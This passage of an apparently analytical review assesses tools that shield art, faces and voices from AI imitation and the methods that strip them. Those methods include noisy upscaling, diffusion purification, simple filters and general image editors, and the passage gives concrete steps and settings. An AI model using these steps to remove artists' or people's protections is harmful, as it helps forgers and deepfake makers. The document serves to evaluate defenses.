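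Cao and colleagues counted a generated image as a successful imitation if the artist's genre was among an automatic classifier's top three predictions. The success rate was 90.8% for models trained on clean art, 42.5% for models trained on Glazed art and 87.0% for models trained on Glazed art processed with IMPRESS. They also tried adding the same consistency requirement to Glaze's objective, so that protected pictures would pass the check, but IMPRESS still brought the rate back up to 81.9%. On photographs protected with PhotoGuard, IMPRESS had no clear advantage over heavy JPEG compression.

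Glaze's developers were unimpressed. Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, ran the code themselves and made several objections:

- The original tests focused on famous painters such as Monet and Van Gogh, whose styles the generator already knew. With two living artists, Karla Ortiz and Kim Van Deun, the imitations contained many artifacts.
- IMPRESS did badly on smooth painting styles, even for historical artists.
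- It blurred clean pictures and removed their texture.
- The classifier was a poor judge, since it still labels a ruined cubist painting as cubist.

The last objection is correct, though the measure came from the original Glaze paper, and Glaze's developers had stopped using it only that October. The other objections rest on a handful of example pictures that Shan and colleagues judged by eye. They thought that the average online worker lacked the expertise to judge imitations and that professional artists could be too expensive to hire, which left no agreed way to settle the dispute.

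### Noisy upscaling

Hönig and colleagues then found a simpler method that worked better. Glaze's developers had already tested their tool against compressing a picture as a JPEG and then enlarging it with an upscaler, a model that fills in plausible detail. They had reported that the protection held, but Hönig and colleagues found that the upscaler was magnifying the JPEG artifacts.

The upscaler they used, a public one from the Stable Diffusion family, had learned from pictures with added random noise, and it takes a setting for how much noise to expect. It had no such training for JPEG damage. They therefore replaced the compression with noise:

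1. Add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the protected picture.
2. Run the upscaler with its denoising setting close to the maximum.

Adding noise alone leaves the perturbation in place, as the arithmetic above suggests, and upscaling alone roughly preserves it. Together they produced pictures with no visible noise or perturbation. By the DiffPure formula, this amount of noise keeps about 99% of the variance, so the upscaler can still use much of the original image.

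Removing the protection took 217 seconds per picture on one graphics card, or about 65 minutes for the 18 pictures used to copy an artist. Adding it with Glaze took roughly as long, about four minutes per picture, though on a weaker card.

### The test with human raters

To compare removal methods fairly, Hönig and colleagues chose ten artists. Five were historical, including Albrecht Dürer, Edvard Munch and Edward Hopper. The other five were living artists from the portfolio site ArtStation, and the team checked that Stable Diffusion 2.1 couldn't already imitate them when prompted with their names.

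They took 18 pictures by each artist and protected them with Glaze 1.1.1 at its strongest setting, or with Mist or Anti-DreamBooth at a budget of 8/255. They then either left the protection in place or tried to remove it with one of four methods: noisy upscaling, random noise alone, DiffPure with the larger model SDXL, or IMPRESS++, an extended version of IMPRESS that needs access to the generator's inner workings. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the resulting pictures and used each fine-tuned model to generate images from ten prompts, such as "a golden apple" and "a village in a thunderstorm".

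Five raters then compared each image with one made from the same artist's unprotected work, judging quality and style separately. An artist's success rate is the share of the 50 votes (ten prompts times five raters) that went to images made from protected art.

A rate of 50% means no protection is left, because raters who can't tell the two images apart split their votes evenly. If the protection still works perfectly, the rate should be close to 0%.

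The table gives the average success rates over all ten artists and both questions.

| Removal method | Anti-DreamBooth | Glaze | Mist |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 26.5% | 14.2% |
| Random noise | 25.9% | 32.5% | 28.2% |
| IMPRESS++ | 30.4% | 31.6% | 34.5% |
| DiffPure | 28.8% | 34.8% | 36.6% |
| Noisy upscaling | 44.5% | 40.5% | 43.5% |
| Best of the four | 54.5% | 53.9% | 57.7% |

Noisy upscaling was clearly the best single method, with a median success rate above 40% for every tool. It worked about equally well for historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%). The objection that purification works only on famous painters therefore doesn't apply to noisy upscaling, whether or not it holds for IMPRESS.

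Careless raters would also produce a rate of 50%, which would make any protection look broken. In a pilot study, the answers were barely better than random. The team then added a training session and hidden control questions, and accepted only raters who got at least 80% of the controls right. The first row of the table suggests that these raters were paying attention, because people clicking at random would not have rejected Mist's unpurified results so consistently.

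Hönig and colleagues also examined the cases where all five raters preferred the image made from unprotected art, even after noisy upscaling. In many of them, both images were clean but neither looked much like the artist's work, because the generator had failed to learn the style even from unprotected pictures.

### How much protection was left

Hönig and colleagues conclude that their best methods give results indistinguishable, on average, from training on unprotected art. This slightly overstates how well noisy upscaling works alone. With Glaze, eight of the ten artists had success rates below 50%, so a little protection probably remained. But a difference that raters notice in about 60% of comparisons would be little help to an artist who is losing commissions.

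The bottom row of the table supports the team's conclusion less than it seems to. For each prompt, the team picked whichever of the four methods the raters had liked most and compared its image with a single attempt from unprotected art. Choosing the method after seeing the ratings raises the score. If all four methods had removed the protection completely and the raters had chosen at random, the best of four would have scored about 60% or more, so 50% is the wrong benchmark for that row. The row does show that a forger who tries all four methods and keeps the best picture will usually get a result at least as good as one attempt with unprotected art.

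Protection also varied a lot between artists. For one anonymous living artist, noisy upscaling reached only 21% against Glaze and 17% against Mist, and the best of four methods stayed below 35% for all three tools. Hönig and colleagues observe that removal worked worst for artists whom the generator imitated badly even without protection. That doesn't fully explain the low rates, since two equally bad imitations should still split the votes evenly. Protection seems to have partly survived for this artist. But artists can't check whether their own protection would survive, so a tool that protects one artist in ten isn't much use to them.

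The raters also compared original artworks with upscaled versions to check whether upscaling damages the art. They preferred the upscaled version 50% of the time for quality and 48.3% for style. This test covered only 12 artworks by six artists.

### Glaze and an ordinary training script

Glaze's more basic problem was that imitation already had a 26.5% success rate without any removal, well above the rates for the other two tools. In Glaze's original evaluation, imitation failed for 4% of images made from unprotected art and succeeded for 6% of those made from protected art. Raters have a reason to prefer the image made from protected art only in those cases, so the rate should have been at most 10%.

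The main difference seems to have been the fine-tuning script. Hönig and colleagues used a standard one from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code. It was not designed to defeat Glaze. The script they got from Glaze's developers used a different training method and trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, although the Glaze paper named version 2.1. That script also produced much worse imitations from unprotected art. The two versions share the encoder that Glaze targets, so the encoder can't explain the gap.

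The original evaluation tested Glaze against a forger with poor tools. The direct comparison of the two scripts consists of example pictures for one artist, but the raters' votes for all ten artists support the same conclusion. An artist can't control which script a forger uses, and here an ordinary choice of script removed part of the protection without any deliberate attempt to remove it.

### Glaze 2.1

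New versions of Glaze and Mist came out after the rating study had ended. Hönig and colleagues tried noisy upscaling on Glaze 2.0 and Mist v2 and found that it still worked almost perfectly. The new perturbations were also easier to see. These tests were small, used pictures by one cartoon-style artist, and had no raters.

The team told Glaze's developers about its results before publishing them. The developers replied on the Glaze website, confirming that noisy upscaling removed much of version 1's protection and had some effect on version 2.0. They released Glaze 2.1 with what they called short-term tweaks against the method, and said they were planning a stronger update.

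Their main objection was that noisy upscaling destroys the style along with the perturbation. They compared it to firing many small pellets at a picture and having a model fill in the holes. The more of Glaze a forger removes this way, the more of the artist's detail is lost. They reported the most damage in faces, textured art and high-contrast art.

This is plausible, and DiffPure faces the same trade-off. But the developers first tested with their own version of the upscaler. After Hönig and colleagues shared the real code, the developers acknowledged in an update that it produced better pictures. They still maintained that Glaze 2.1 protects better than earlier versions, though they said results vary widely between styles and artists. Their evidence is a few sample images, with no ratings or scores, so it is hard to tell how much version 2.1 improved protection.

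They found that noisy upscaling works best on smooth areas and clear colours, whereas IMPRESS struggled with smooth styles. This is probably because IMPRESS adds a second perturbation, which shows up on a flat surface, while an upscaler can easily redraw such a surface. A forger can choose between the two methods by looking at the artist's work.

Even if Glaze 2.1 fully resists noisy upscaling, it can't protect art already published with earlier versions. The developers reply that artists will update the tool and "re-glaze their images as needed", but re-glazing doesn't change the copies that forgers and internet archives already have. Hönig and colleagues needed only 18 pictures per artist, and most working artists probably had that many online before version 2.1 came out.

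The stronger update doesn't seem to have been released either, since the Glaze download page still offered version 2.1 in May 2026. In July 2026, a statement on the Glaze site listed IMPRESS and noisy upscaling as the only two known attacks, although the removal program LightShed had come out in 2025.

### Faces

Protections for photographs of people have done no better. In *Fragile by Design*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Anti-DreamBooth and three tools based on it, HF-ADB, SimAC and DisDiff. The setup favored the protector because the perturbations targeted the exact model and training prompt that the remover would use, though the protector did not know the removal method.

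Two of the three removal methods, DiffPure and GrIDPure, regenerated the image. GrIDPure applies DiffPure to overlapping patches of the photograph in several rounds, with little noise in each, and blends each result with the previous one to preserve more detail. The third method used no AI. It ran a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour, and then a guided filter, which uses the input picture to restore the edges.

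The remover then trained DreamBooth on the photographs. The table shows how similar the faces generated for the prompt "a photo of sks person" were to the real person. Lower similarity means better protection. Without protection, the similarity was 0.69.

| Protection | No removal | Two filters | DiffPure | GrIDPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| HF-ADB | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
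| SimAC | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| DisDiff | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

When the prompt asked for a portrait photograph instead, three of the tools did far better before removal. A detector found no face in 87% to 100% of the images, compared with 13% for unprotected photographs. After DiffPure, it found no face in 23% to 30%.

All these figures come from one person's photographs and 30 generated images per prompt, so small differences aren't meaningful. Chen and colleagues report the same pattern for a second person, whose photographs were protected with SimAC. They say it also holds for other people, but they didn't average the results because scores vary so much between people and prompts. They didn't purify any unprotected photographs for comparison. Park and colleagues did process unprotected photographs, and found much the same pattern with noisy upscaling.

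The filters may be the more worrying result for users. Two standard functions in a free image-processing library removed the protection from SimAC and DisDiff, and running them takes no machine-learning skill. Someone trying to remove protection like this may not need to regenerate the image. DiffPure wasn't much harder to use, at about four seconds per photograph.

HF-ADB is an exception. Its developers put stronger perturbations into the finest detail of the photograph, hoping that these would be harder to remove. Chen and colleagues found that the perturbations tended to survive purification but had not protected the person even before it. When the team combined HF-ADB with SimAC, the two protected well before DiffPure but failed completely afterwards.

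### Voices

Sound recordings have the same problem. A modern voice-cloning model needs only a few seconds of a person's speech. Several tools add a barely audible perturbation to recordings so that the clone sounds like someone else. *De-AntiFake* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested three of these tools (AntiFake, AttackVC and VoiceGuard) against six cloning models, using recordings of 25 speakers.

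They measured how often a speaker-verification system, like one a bank might use, accepted the cloned voice as the real person. One such system accepted between 4% and 16% of clones made from protected speech, depending on the tool. After AudioPure, a version of DiffPure for sound, had processed the protected speech, the system accepted between 45% and 78% of the clones.

The purified recordings sounded muffled, and different speakers' voices sounded more alike. Adding more noise removed more of the perturbation, but also more of what made each voice distinctive. To recover the lost detail, Fan and colleagues added a second diffusion model, which uses a transcript of the recording and the typical sound of each phoneme, a basic unit of speech. This works because the perturbations disguise the speaker but hardly affect the words. With the second stage, the system accepted 76% to 86% of clones.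 In a listening test with 20 people, these clones also sounded more like the real speaker than clones made after earlier purification methods.

The second model trained only on clean speech and purified copies of it, so its training required no examples from any protection tool. Purification makes clean and protected recordings so similar that a repair learned on purified clean speech also works on purified protected speech.

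Fan and colleagues then gave the protector full access to the removal method and recalculated AttackVC's perturbations against it. The verification system still accepted more than 80% of the clones. But the gradient through the many denoising steps is very hard to compute, so they used two shortcuts. One computes the gradient as if the whole purification changed nothing, and the other covers only the first stage. A protector with a more accurate gradient might have done better.

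## Whether a protector who expects regeneration can resist it

Most protections that fail under regeneration were not designed to withstand it. A protector who expects it could compute the perturbation against the model that will redraw the image, as some already do for JPEG compression. This is harder now that removers can use almost any image editor instead of a few specialized methods.

### Removal with an ordinary image editor

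Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, removed protections with general image-to-image models, which redraw a picture to follow a text prompt. The prompts were as simple as "Denoise the image". The team did not train the models for the task or use any knowledge of how the protections worked. They used four open-weight models (Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1) and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

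Of the six protection schemes in the eight case studies, only UnGANable and Mist are designed to disrupt misuse. The other four (SIREN, PRC, VINE and Tree-Ring) are marks that let somebody recognize a picture, or an imitation of it, afterwards. Marking is the easier task because the owner's detector is built to find the mark and can add up faint traces over the whole picture, while a protective perturbation has to mislead a model that the remover controls. If regeneration destroys a mark, a protective perturbation of similar strength probably wouldn't survive either, but a mark's survival is only weak evidence that a protective perturbation would survive.

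The table covers the four schemes for which the team reported results on every open model. For UnGANable, it shows the share of faces that a forger could reproduce, so a high number means successful removal. For the marks, it shows how often the detector still found the mark, so a low number means successful removal.

| Scheme | No removal | DiffPure | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.1 |
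|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnGANable (faces reproduced) | 0% | 48.3% | 63.3% | 63.7% | 77.8% | 76.1% |
| SIREN (mark found) | 100% | 10.1% | 14.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| PRC (mark found) | 100% | 28.0% | 87.8% | 0.0% | 26.2% | 25.8% |
| VINE (mark found) | 100% | 99.1% | 98.6% | 72.0% | 81.7% | 87.8% |

UnGANable defends against an older kind of face manipulation, which uses a generator called a GAN. The forger searches for the code from which the GAN would reproduce a photograph, alters the code to change the face, and generates the result. UnGANable's cloak makes the search end at the wrong face. Pleimling and colleagues started with 500 faces and discarded those that UnGANable failed to protect, which is why the match rate without removal is exactly 0%. (The percentages fit a remaining set of 234, so the cloak seems to have failed on more than half of the faces before anyone tried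 to remove it.)

After Stable Diffusion 3 had redrawn the pictures, 77.8% of the reproduced faces matched the right person. Regeneration accounts for only part of this result, because a slight blur alone achieved 63.3%. The pictures were only 256 pixels wide, so the team enlarged them with a Stable Diffusion upscaler before using any of the four models. The upscaler may also have removed some of the cloak.

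SIREN adds a faint coating to artists' pictures. A personalized generator learns the coating along with the style and reproduces it in its own images, so the artist can run a statistical test for it on a sample of 30 generated images. Pleimling and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 819 coated pictures of Pokémon, and every sample tested positive. When FLUX redrew the pictures before training, 1.6% of samples tested positive. SIREN's designers had built the coating to survive fine-tuning, and the removal method they considered most effective still left a detection rate of 59.1%.

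The team's method needed tuning but no inside knowledge. For each scheme, they reported the best of eight prompts and chose how much noise to add, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (the picture is replaced). Their settings ranged from 0.025 for UnGANable to 0.45 for Tree-Ring. With an average prompt, Stable Diffusion 3 would have reproduced 68.6% of UnGANable's faces, compared with 77.8% for the best one. A remover who downloads the protection tool can do the same tuning on their own pictures.

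### The user study on Mist

Pleimling and colleagues compared their method with specialized removal tools on Mist. In one test, they trained a generator on 19 Van Gogh paintings protected with Mist. A classifier listed the right style among its top three guesses for 1.3% of the generated images when Mist was intact, 48.2% after the specialized tool INSIGHT, and 74.6% after FLUX. The ranking is clear, but the test measures only genre, and the team gave no figure for unprotected paintings.

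They also ran a user study, with 100 pictures of cats in 20 groups of five. For each group they used Textual Inversion, a personalization method that leaves the generator unchanged and learns a new word for the subject. Fifteen people compared images based on unprotected pictures with images based on Mist-protected ones, some of them after an attempt to remove the protection. Three people judged each pair, and the table shows how often the majority found the image based on unprotected pictures more realistic.

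| What the remover did to the Mist-protected pictures | Unprotected version looked more realistic |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 44% |
| Noisy upscaling | 85% |
| LightShed | 90% |
| FLUX.1 | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 18% |

GPT-4o's results looked better than images based on the untouched originals. In a second study with six people and 40 pairs, GPT-4o's results looked more realistic than LightShed's in 94% of pairs and more realistic than those from noisy upscaling in 95%.

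These results are hard to interpret as a test of removal because Mist had barely hindered the imitation. As the first row shows, people found the images from protected pictures noisier in every pair, but otherwise about as realistic as the unprotected versions. Noisy upscaling and LightShed apparently made the pictures worse than leaving Mist in place. That conflicts with Hönig and colleagues, whose raters found noisy upscaling the most effective single method on artworks. The small pictures and the weaker personalization method may explain the difference.

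A cat is also an easy subject for GPT-4o, which redraws freely, because any attractive cat satisfies the raters. A forger needs a particular person's face. When the team gave GPT-4o the faces that Stable Diffusion 3 had failed to recover from UnGANable, the overall match rate rose only from 77.8% to 78.6%.

### Why newer models did better

Pleimling and colleagues offer several explanations for the success of recent models. The encoder compresses the picture to what matters for its appearance and may drop the perturbation. Newer models also use better denoising methods, have learned from enormous collections of clean pictures, and follow instructions such as "remove noise" more closely.

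Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest of the four open models, was the least effective against every scheme in the first table. But SDXL removed more of all three marks than the newer Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX did. FLUX's main advantage was that it changed the pictures less. On SIREN's pictures it scored 0.050 on LPIPS, the measure of visible difference, while SDXL scored 0.136. This lets a remover add more noise with FLUX, and raising its noise setting from 0.15 to 0.25 cut PRC's detection rate from 25.8% to 0.2%.

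Omitting the prompt for FLUX raised SIREN's detection rate from 1.6% to 47.2%. The other three models did about as well on SIREN without a prompt as with one.

Two marks were harder to remove. VINE hides a watermark in an existing picture, mainly in its coarse patterns, and survived FLUX 87.8% of the time. Tree-Ring puts its mark in the random noise from which a generator draws a picture, so the mark shapes the content. It was still detected 79.1% of the time after FLUX and 68.1% after GPT-4o. UnMarker, a specialized removal tool, was less effective against Tree-Ring than either model, but adding a 10% crop cut detection to 17.6%. GPT-4o with the same crop cut it to 56.0%. Tree-Ring's durability doesn't help someone protect a photograph, since the mark has to be there before a generator draws the picture.

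### Two attempts to plan for the remover

A protector who knows about these models could include one when calculating the perturbation. Pleimling and colleagues tried this for UnGANable and SIREN and failed both times.

UnGANable improves its cloak over many small steps. The team had SDXL redraw the picture after each step so that the next step would account for the redrawing. They tested this on 17 faces whose ordinary cloaks SDXL had removed, and the new cloaks protected only three. UnGANable's objective increases as the cloak moves the picture's features away from the original, so it should rise during the search. Without SDXL it rose steadily, but with SDXL it levelled off at around 0.11 after four steps.

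Pleimling and colleagues retrained both the network that adds SIREN's coating and the detector that looks for it, using FLUX to redraw the coated pictures in each of 20 rounds of training. The training loss, which should fall, rose and then fluctuated between 0.25 and 0.40. The detection rate was 99.1% for a coating trained without FLUX and zero for the one trained with it. The researchers conclude that nobody can design such a countermeasure for SIREN.

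### A limit or a weak search

Their conclusion is too strong. The search may have failed because no perturbation within the budget can survive, or because it missed one that could. A flat loss curve fits either explanation, but the details of both experiments suggest that the search was weak.

In the UnGANable experiment, SDXL redrew the picture between steps, but the published description doesn't mention computing gradients through SDXL. Without those gradients, each step changes the picture in a way that would work if SDXL didn't redraw it afterward, and SDXL then undoes part of the change. The objective would stop improving once SDXL removed as much as each step gained, even if a resistant cloak existed.

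The SIREN experiment has a simpler problem, which is that the team scored the new coating with the detector they had trained without FLUX. If the new coating looked different from the old one, that detector could miss it even if it had survived perfectly. The rising loss suggests that training went badly, but the score of zero is very weak evidence that the coating didn't survive.

Better searches have worked against purification in image classification. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran PGD through a simplified diffusion purifier and averaged over its random noise, as in expectation over transformation. They then tested the resulting images on other purifiers, including simple filters, JPEG compression and several diffusion methods. At a budget of only 4/255, the classifier was still wrong in 80.4% of cases on average. They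 also say that treating the purifier as if it changed nothing, one of the shortcuts Fan and colleagues used for voices, is ineffective against diffusion purifiers.

Fooling a classifier is easier than protecting a work, though, because any wrong label counts as success and Wang and colleagues had full access to the classifier. A protector has to ruin a whole edit or training run on a model that somebody else chooses.

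In *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025), Yang, Cao and colleagues explain that the full calculation is hard for protective perturbations because the gradient has to pass back through every denoising step. Tracking just five steps of a 2 GB purifier took up to 25 GB of memory, and the gradient may shrink to nothing or explode along the way. They also cite an earlier attempt to pass gradients through the whole process, which failed even though it used a faster sampling method to save memory.

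They also argue that purification is too random for a protector to control the purified picture precisely enough for a perturbation to survive. They purified a clean picture and its perturbed copy 100 times each, and the two groups of results, when plotted, overlapped more as the noise increased. The inference is reasonable for a single result, but a small, consistent shift could still matter on average, and Wang and colleagues did average over random draws.

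They also found that a purifier working directly on pixels is hard to attack because it has no encoder, the weak point that most protections exploit. SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX all have encoders, so a protector may have a better chance against these general models than against DiffPure, provided the remover uses a model whose encoder the protector has attacked.

To resist regeneration, a protection has to keep working at every level of noise the remover can add without making the face unrecognizable.

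### AntiPure

Yang and colleagues responded with AntiPure, a tool that attacks the purifier itself. It is designed to make the purifier damage the picture, so that the personalized model learns that damage rather than a harmful pattern carried through purification.

A purifier that adds little noise keeps the coarse structure of its input and redraws the fine detail, so AntiPure attacks the fine detail. Its PGD search maximizes the average of

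L_noise + 0.5 · w · L_freq + 0.5 · exp(−‖ε_wrong − ε_right‖²)

over random noise and noise levels. The three terms work as follows:

- L_noise is the purifier's own error in predicting the noise.
- L_freq measures the finest patterns in the purifier's estimate of the clean picture, which AntiPure divides into small patches. Raising it leaves a faint grid. The weight w is larger when there is less noise.
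- ε_right is the purifier's prediction when it knows the true noise level, and ε_wrong is its prediction when told that the picture is almost pure noise. Making the two alike prevents the purifier from adjusting its work to the noise level.

The tests used GrIDPure, the multi-round version of DiffPure, as the purifier and limited perturbations to 8/255 of the full pixel range. AntiPure's changes were less visible than those of four older tools on one version of LPIPS (0.139 on one set of faces, against 0.147 to 0.202), though Mist's changes were slightly less visible than AntiPure's on another version for the same faces.

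The team put protected photographs of 50 people through 40 rounds of purification, then trained DreamBooth on them. The generated faces scored 0.611 for likeness with AntiPure and 0.642 with Anti-DreamBooth, the best older tool. Unprotected photographs gave 0.694, but the team hadn't purified those, so some of the difference may come from purification itself. On a second set of 50 people, AntiPure scored 0.548 and the best older tool 0.592.

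These reductions are small, and a detector still found a face in about 90% of AntiPure's images. Yang and colleagues concede that their tool may not hide a person's identity. They argue that it leaves enough artifacts for people to recognize a fake, and its images scored much worse for quality than those made from unprotected photographs (43.6 against 15.9 on BRISQUE). Visible artifacts could help against a fake meant to deceive voters, but they do much less for somebody whose classmates share a humiliating picture.

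The remover in these tests didn't adapt. AntiPure's search had full access to the purifier the remover used, and the paper leaves unknown purifiers to future work. An adaptive remover could start by purifying less, since in a separate test AntiPure's likeness score fell from 0.636 after 10 rounds to 0.599 after 40, while Anti-DreamBooth's rose from 0.602 to 0.639. A remover could also try ordinary compression first, since AntiPure relies on fine patterns and the paper attributes its weaker results on the first set of faces to JPEG compression.

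### Changing the starting noise

Devulapally, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Diffusion Unlearning*, report stronger resistance. Their tool doesn't add a pattern to the pixels, but has a generator redraw the photograph from slightly altered noise:

1. Encode the photograph, and run the generator's process in reverse to find the noise from which it would draw that photograph.
2. Alter the noise with a small network, trained to make personalization fail while keeping the visible change within the budget.
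3. Turn the altered noise back into a picture in four denoising steps.

The number of steps is a compromise, because a single step makes the picture look bad and many steps let the denoiser correct the alteration, which removes the protection.

At a budget of 10/255, the protected pictures scored 42.3 decibels on PSNR, a typical change of about two levels out of 255. Older tools scored around 32.7, or about six levels. The 42.3 is surprisingly good for pictures that have passed through Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder, which lose some detail themselves. Devulapally and colleagues say they computed it with a frozen personalization pipeline, so it may not measure the difference from the original photograph.

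After 15 steps of purification with DiffPure, the likeness of personalized faces was 0.58 on one dataset, compared with 0.78 for the best older tool. On another dataset, the scores were 0.60 and 0.64. The comparison doesn't include unprotected photographs. Fifteen steps is also very light purification. On the usual 1,000-step schedule, it would replace less than 1% of the picture's variance with noise, less than noisy upscaling does.

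The team then tried 10, 25, 50, 150 and 250 steps. Personalization kept failing up to 150 steps, and the right person appeared only at around 250. On the same schedule, 150 steps would replace about a fifth of the variance with noise, so this would be impressive resistance if it held for most people. But the only evidence is example pictures, with no scores at these settings. In those pictures, the remover defeated the protection at 250 steps just by adding more noise, and the person was still recognizable.

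### Coarse patterns

AntiPure exploits the detail that a purifier redraws. Pleimling and colleagues instead suggest hiding the perturbation in the coarse structure that regeneration keeps, where the model would treat it as part of the picture.

Coarse patterns also affect editors strongly. When Guo and colleagues added noise at different frequencies to photographs, the lowest frequencies changed FLUX.2-klein's edits the most and the highest changed them little. Their tool, SRIM, kept its full effect after the protected photographs passed through FLUX.2's encoder and decoder (it scored 0.400, compared with 0.398 before). This step is the part of regeneration that adds no noise, and it uses the same encoder that SRIM had attacked. Adding noise and then saving as a JPEG reduced the score to between 0.077 and 0.112. They didn't test SRIM against a diffusion model that redraws the photograph.

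Coarse patterns usually last longer, but not always under GrIDPure. Yang and colleagues found that SimAC, whose patterns have smoother edges than Anti-DreamBooth's, lost more of its effect under GrIDPure. *Anti-Tamper Protection for Unauthorized Individual Image Generation* (2025) also reports that GrIDPure is an exception, and that different purifiers alter different frequencies. Coarse patterns are also easier to see. At the same budget, SRIM's changes scored 0.207 on LPIPS after the photographs were shrunk to one megapixel, and Mist's scored 0.153.

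VINE shows how a coarse design can fail. Pleimling and colleagues noticed that its watermark left visible traces along the edges of pictures, so they cropped 0.7% of each picture, a strip one or two pixels wide on each side, and enlarged the rest to the original size. The detection rate fell from 100% to 6.6%, whereas redrawing the whole picture with SDXL had left it at 72.0%.

They conclude that the watermark depended on the edge pixels. The crop also shifted and stretched the rest of the picture slightly, which can defeat a fine perturbation, as Parlayıcı and colleagues found with face cloaks. A shift of two pixels should barely affect a coarse pattern, so on either explanation VINE depended on broad shapes less than its designers intended. Including small crops in training would probably fix this. Until someone does that, VINE's good result against FLUX is weak evidence for coarse patterns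 in general.

### What a decisive test would need

None of these studies pits a strong protector against a strong remover. Pleimling and colleagues had a weak protector, while Yang's and Devulapally's teams had removers who didn't adapt. A better test could work like this:

1. The protector runs the whole removal process inside the search, with accurate gradients, and averages over many random redraws.
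2. The testers raise the budget until the perturbation visibly ruins the photograph. With an unlimited budget, the protector could simply replace the face with another one, which would survive purification. A search that still fails at a very large budget is therefore broken, and its failure at 8/255 means nothing.
3. The protector fixes a normal budget and releases both the photographs and the tool.
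4. The remover chooses any model, prompt, crop and amount of noise, and may combine them.
5. The remover processes unprotected photographs in the same way, and then edits both sets or trains a model on each.
6. People who know the faces, or a recognition system, judge whether the protected photographs produced a worse likeness.

When the purifier is itself a search, as IMPRESS is, the protector's gradient calculation in the first step has to account for how the perturbation changes the purifier's own gradients, according to *TARO* (2026). Treating the purifier's gradients as constants leaves out part of the calculation and makes the purifier look stronger than it is.

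In the fifth step, the remover should also use an editor other than the protector's surrogate. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) sets the standard that edits of protected pictures must remain unreliable, or clearly worse than edits of clean pictures, after both purification and a change of editor.

The protective diffusion model of Park and colleagues would suit such a test. Noisy upscaling removed nearly all its protection, but it had been trained only against JPEG, resizing and added noise. The developers could replace these with an upscaler or a model such as FLUX in the same training stage, and they would need to compute the demanding gradients only during training, not for every photograph. If a generator trained this way passed the large-budget check and a remover still defeated its protection at 12/255, that would be much better evidence of a real limit than the loss curves for UnGANable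 and SIREN.

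## Whether protection carries over to models and editors the protector never saw

A remover can sometimes defeat the protection by editing the picture with a model other than the protector's surrogate, without cleaning it first. New image editors come out every few months, so a perturbation computed on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2023 has to work on the editors people use in 2026.

### Why a perturbation depends on its surrogate

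In a simple linear model, the protector's small changes add up because each one matches the sign of its weight. In a second model with different weights, some of those changes have the opposite sign to their weights and cancel part of the effect. If all the weights are about the same size and their signs match across the two models for a share p of the pixel values, the perturbation keeps 2p − 1 of its effect. A 60% match leaves 20% of the effect, and a 50% match leaves no more than random noise would produce.

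Real networks agree more often than chance because they learn from similar pictures, and adversarial images often transfer between classifiers. Editors are harder to disrupt because a partial effect may not be enough. An editor disrupted a fifth as much may just produce a slightly different edit, whereas a classifier gives a wrong label as soon as the picture crosses a decision boundary, which may take only a fraction of the full effect. Nasery and colleagues note that perturbations made against one diffusion model generally fail on another.

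Newer editors lack much of what the older protection tools attack. The encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 turns a 512 by 512 picture into a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers per cell. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX have separately trained encoders with 16 numbers per cell. A perturbation that moves the old encoder's output towards plain grey need not move the new encoders' output at all. The newer models also use different text encoders, which matters for perturbations computed with a particular prompt.

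Newer editors also use a different denoiser. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses a U-Net, a convolutional network that receives the prompt through separate layers, and it usually edits by adding noise to the photograph's latent or by filling in a masked area. Editors such as FLUX.1 Kontext and Step1X-Edit use a transformer, which processes the instruction, the original photograph and the new picture as one sequence. They start the new picture from pure noise and use the photograph as input throughout.

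Even on a single model, a different editing method can make protection disappear. Hong and colleagues used CLIP to score how well edits matched their prompts. One version of their tool lowered the score from 25.0 to 18.3 for the editing method MasaCtrl. For one form of another method, Prompt-to-Prompt, the score was 25.9 without protection and 26.0 with it. (Glaze had a similar problem with an ordinary change of fine-tuning script.)

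### How much protection reaches a newer model

*Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether protection transfers between Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 3 and InstructPix2Pix, an older editor built from Stable Diffusion 1.5. It uses PSNR to compare the edit of each protected picture with the edit of the original. A lower score means the two edits differ more, which usually counts as better protection.

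Protection carried over well between the two older models. Mist scored 16.1 when computed and tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and 16.4 when computed on InstructPix2Pix instead. Stable Diffusion 3 was much more resistant. Five protections computed on the older models scored between 20.7 and 22.1 on it, while three computed on Stable Diffusion 3 itself scored between 17.9 and 18.4.

The transferred protections may have had little more effect than random noise. *SPIN* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a random perturbation on Stable Diffusion 3 and reported a PSNR of 20.8. On LPIPS, where higher means a bigger difference, nine of the ten transferred results were somewhat better than random noise (0.31 to 0.36, against 0.28). The comparison is rough because the two studies used different pictures and instructions, but it suggests that only a small part of the protection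 carried over to the newer model.

The team's own tool, TDAE, tries to improve transfer in two ways. It looks for a perturbation whose effect doesn't change sharply when the perturbation itself changes a little, in the hope that such an effect will also survive a change of model. It does this by minimizing

−L(δ) + λ · ‖∇L(δ)‖

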